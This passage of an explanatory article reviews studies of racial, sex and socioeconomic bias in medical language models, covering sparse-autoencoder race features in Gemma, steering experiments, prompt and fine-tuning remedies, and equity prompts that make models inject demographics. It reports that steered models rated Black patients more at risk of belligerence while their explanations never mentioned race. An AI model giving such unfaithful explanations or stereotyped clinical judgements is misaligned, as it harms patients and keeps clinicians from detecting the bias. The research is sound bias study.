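Here $w_i$ is the fixed pattern for feature $i$, $z_i$ is how active that feature is, and $b$ is a constant. The autoencoders in this study had about 16,000 features, only a few of which were active at any one time. Researchers can look at the text that activates a feature to guess what it represents. They can also change $z_i$, put the altered list back into the model and see how its answer changes.

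Feature labels are guesses and need checking in a medical setting. A public database labelled one Gemma feature "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs", but in hospital notes it responded to mentions of heart valve replacements. Ahsan and Wallace therefore had another model write new labels based on hospital notes.

In each model, the feature that best predicted whether a patient was Black or White responded strongly to "Black" and "African-American". It also responded to some conditions that are more common in Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy, and to cocaine use, gunshot wounds, prison and fights with the police. A feature in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, showed a similar pattern.

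Only 4.3% of the notes mentioned race, but this feature still carried some information about the patient's race. If one note about a Black patient and one about a White patient were picked at random, the feature would be more active in the Black patient's note 63% of the time in the smaller model and 72% of the time in the larger one.

The models do use one feature for race, cocaine and prison, but the way Ahsan and Wallace picked it may have favoured a feature that combines them. If notes about cocaine or prison were more common among this hospital's Black patients, a feature that responded to those topics as well as to race would have predicted race better than one that responded to race alone, and so would have been more likely to be picked.

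### Turning the feature up and down

Ahsan and Wallace tested whether the feature affects answers by turning it up while the models processed 500 summaries of hospital stays. The models had to state the patient's race and whether the patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. With the feature turned up, the smaller model labeled every patient Black, and the share it classified as at risk rose by 51 percentage points. The larger model labeled 78% of patients Black, and its at-risk share rose by 80 points. Turning up a feature for White patients lowered the at-risk share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 points in the larger one.

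None of the models' explanations mentioned race. In the printed example, the model attributed the risk to stress, anxiety and medication for a mental health condition, so a doctor reading it would have had no reason to suspect a stereotype.

The feature responds to gunshot wounds and fights with the police as well as to race, although Ahsan and Wallace describe turning it up as changing only the patient's race. Turning it up may have directly made the patient seem violent, which would also explain why the models didn't mention race. The comparison with White patients is also imperfect because the researchers had to use a feature from a different layer. They set the strength partly by how often it made the models answer yes, so these effects are probably near the largest this method could produce.

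Switching the feature off worked well when the models invented patients. Ahsan and Wallace asked for 500 vignettes for each of three conditions that strongly activate the feature. The table gives the percentage that described a Black patient.

| Condition | No change | Prompt against stereotypes | Feature switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| History of cocaine abuse | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 85% | 71% | 52% |
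| Uterine fibroids | 99% | 84% | 73% |

A lower figure isn't necessarily more accurate, because two of these conditions are more common in Black women and the study doesn't compare its results with patient statistics. But 73% is probably too high for fibroids, because a minority group can have a much higher risk and still make up well under half of the patients.

Removing race was much less effective when the models had to judge a real patient. These tests used either hospital notes with the patient's race inserted or the Q-Pain cases. The larger Gemma had 1.67 times the odds of answering that a patient was at risk of fibroids when her race was listed in the note as African-American instead of White. Switching off all nine of the model's race-related features reduced that ratio only to about 1.58. In three of the five tests, switching off such features had no effect on the racial gap.

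A plain instruction not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four of the five tests. In the fifth, about cocaine, it reversed the gap, and the model's answers showed more suspicion of White patients.

Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in a detailed note, information about race may be spread over many features and mixed with medical facts. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) supports this with evidence from lending. Altering a model's internal activity showed that racial information affected its credit decisions, but sparse autoencoders revealed no feature for race.

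### How this differs from changing a word

Replacing "Black" with "White" in a prompt can affect the answer through any of the model's internal computations. Comparing the answers to the two prompts measures the total effect of a change that could happen in a hospital, but does not show how the model produces that effect.

Turning up a feature changes one part of the model's internal activity while leaving the note unchanged. This can reveal an association that swapping words in the note would miss, such as the link between prison and Black patients in a note that never mentions race. But the altered activity may not match what any real note would produce, and anything else the feature represents is turned up along with race.

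Researchers who try to remove race by deleting the word "Black" from a note leave in everything else that suggests the patient's race. If they switch off a feature inside the model instead, the word stays in the note, and other features can still respond to it.

A newer method does not require finding the right feature. In *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B whether patients had each of 16 diseases, stating in the prompt whether each patient was a man or a woman. They measured how strongly each layer favoured "yes" or "no". If the preference grew between an early layer and the last one, they steered the answer further in that direction. If an early "yes" did not grow, they steered against it, and if the two layers disagreed, they did not steer the answer.

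Changing the stated sex changed the answer for hypertension in 53.5% of cases before the correction and 38.0% afterwards. The test itself may have caused some of these changes, because the researchers did not edit the notes to match the stated sex, so a prompt about a woman could accompany a note that said "he".

The method fixed 17.7% of the model's errors and made 1.3% of its correct answers wrong. Because most answers were correct to begin with, the paper's totals imply that it fixed roughly 390 errors and introduced roughly 190. A hospital might not accept one new error for every two fixed. The alternatives did worse. Two prompts that asked for objective judgement introduced more errors than they fixed, and asking for step-by-step reasoning made almost half of the correct answers wrong.

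*Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* reports, however, that reasoning prompts may reduce differences by race and sex without affecting accuracy.

### Prompts and retraining as remedies

Telling a model to be fair is the easiest remedy. In the *PLOS One* study, it lowered GPT-4o's average word score by 0.26. Having GPT-4o review and correct DeepSeek's answers lowered DeepSeek's average by 0.47. The study tested both remedies only on the word lists, so the results don't show that either would change how a model treats patients.

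*How Can We Diagnose and Treat Bias in Large Language Models* (Benkirane, Kay and Perez-Ortiz, 2024) tested different prompts on difficult published cases, varying each patient's sex and ethnicity. An instruction to avoid bias lowered GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy by 3.8 points for men and 3.9 for women, leaving the gap between them almost unchanged. When the prompt also asked for reasoning, accuracy rose by 1.7 points for men and fell by 0.5 for women. Other models responded differently, and no prompt worked best for all of them.

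They also tried fine-tuning GPT-4o mini, which means training the finished model a little further, on 1,409 cases balanced by sex and ethnicity. The difference in accuracy between women and men shrank from 1.6 points to 1.0. The table shows the results for ethnicity, measured as the difference in accuracy from cases that didn't state one.

| Ethnicity | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
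| Arab | −1.0 points | +5.5 points |
| Asian | −3.5 points | +2.5 points |
| Black | +2.5 points | −2.4 points |
| Hispanic | −1.5 points | +2.5 points |
| White | −3.5 points | +1.5 points |

Answers for Black patients went from the most accurate of any group to the least accurate, and the accuracy gap between the best and worst groups grew from 6.0 points to 7.9. These models are all out of date, but the result is a good reason to check every group after a correction aimed at one of them.

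Bhansali, Westover and Goldenholz (2025), in *Is it possible to vaccinate AI against bias?*, tested an added instruction on six newer models. The instruction was to think about the most likely diagnosis "after all irrelevant facts are removed". One of their two cases was a patient who had collapsed and shaken three times. The patient was a male banker from Texas in one version and an undocumented woman from Mexico with dirty clothes who "smells terrible" in the other. The table shows how often each model diagnosed epilepsy, which the researchers counted as correct, in ten runs of each version.

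| Model | Banker, no instruction | Woman, no instruction | Banker, with instruction | Woman, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 70% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| Grok 4.1 | 60% | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| Kimi-K2 | 40% | 0% | 80% | 30% |

The average gap fell from 45 points to 27, but the gap narrowed in three of the six models and widened in the other three. Grok's gap nearly closed, mainly because Grok stopped diagnosing epilepsy in the banker. In the second case, about whether to change a patient's epilepsy treatment, the average gap fell from 25 points to 8.

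Bhansali and colleagues call this socioeconomic bias, but the patients also differ in sex, nationality and immigration status. Sex may be relevant, since seizures without the abnormal brain activity of epilepsy are more common in women. Each question used only one case, so the percentages measure how stable a model's answer was, not how it would treat poor patients in general.

Another approach is to remove biased wording from the record. Huang and colleagues tried this by having models rewrite stigmatising notes in neutral language before choosing a treatment. But this can't help when an instruction in the prompt leads the model to add a stereotyped detail.

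### When an instruction about equity adds race

Some guidance recommends telling medical models to consider diversity, equity and inclusion. Mardian and Liu (2026), in *Demographic Injection in Medical Language Models under Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion Prompts*, tested the effect of doing this on 47 models, using 500 questions from each of four medical benchmarks. Each model answered four versions of every question: the original, one with an added sentence about equity, one with a neutral medical sentence of similar length, and one with an irrelevant instruction.

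The share of answers that brought up a demographic detail not mentioned in the question rose from 0.7% without an added sentence to 33.1% with the equity sentence. The increase occurred in all 47 models. The irrelevant instruction left the rate at 0.7%, so extra text alone can't explain the increase.

Mardian and Liu describe this as misrepresenting patients, but that description fits only a small part of the 33.1%. About 91% of the additions were general statements about a population, such as how common a disease is in a group. After a second model checked the most serious cases, only 0.71% of all answers to the equity prompts were still classed as attaching an invented detail to the patient.

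The instruction can add race to the answer because a sentence about "racial and ethnic minorities" in the prompt makes words about race more likely. If the question doesn't state the patient's race, a model can follow the instruction to account for racial disparities only by bringing up race itself. Whatever it writes about a group then becomes part of the text it uses to choose its answer.

In the paper's example, a 40-year-old woman has a painless swelling in her neck and signs of an overactive thyroid. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly diagnosed silent thyroiditis when the question had no added sentence and when it had either control sentence. With the equity sentence, it discussed disease rates in "Black and Hispanic women", although the question didn't state the woman's race, and chose Hashimoto's thyroiditis.

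Mardian and Liu haven't examined the models' internal activity, so their similar explanation remains a hypothesis. It fits their finding that rates ranged from 14% to 56% depending on the wording of the equity sentence. Their results also resemble GPT-4's overcorrection when Zack and colleagues told it to avoid bias.

Accuracy fell only slightly, from 72.8% to 72.0%. The judging model attributed a changed answer to the added demographics in 2.4% of responses, and nearly all of these changes were to a wrong answer. Those changes alone would have lowered accuracy by about 2.4 points, not 0.8. Either the equity sentence also corrected some answers, or the judging model attributed some mistakes to demographics that the models would have made anyway.

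A better instruction might tell the model to use only the details in the case and to ask for any missing detail that would change the answer. Mardian and Liu didn't test wording like that, and the epilepsy results suggest that a hospital would have to test it on its own model before relying on it.
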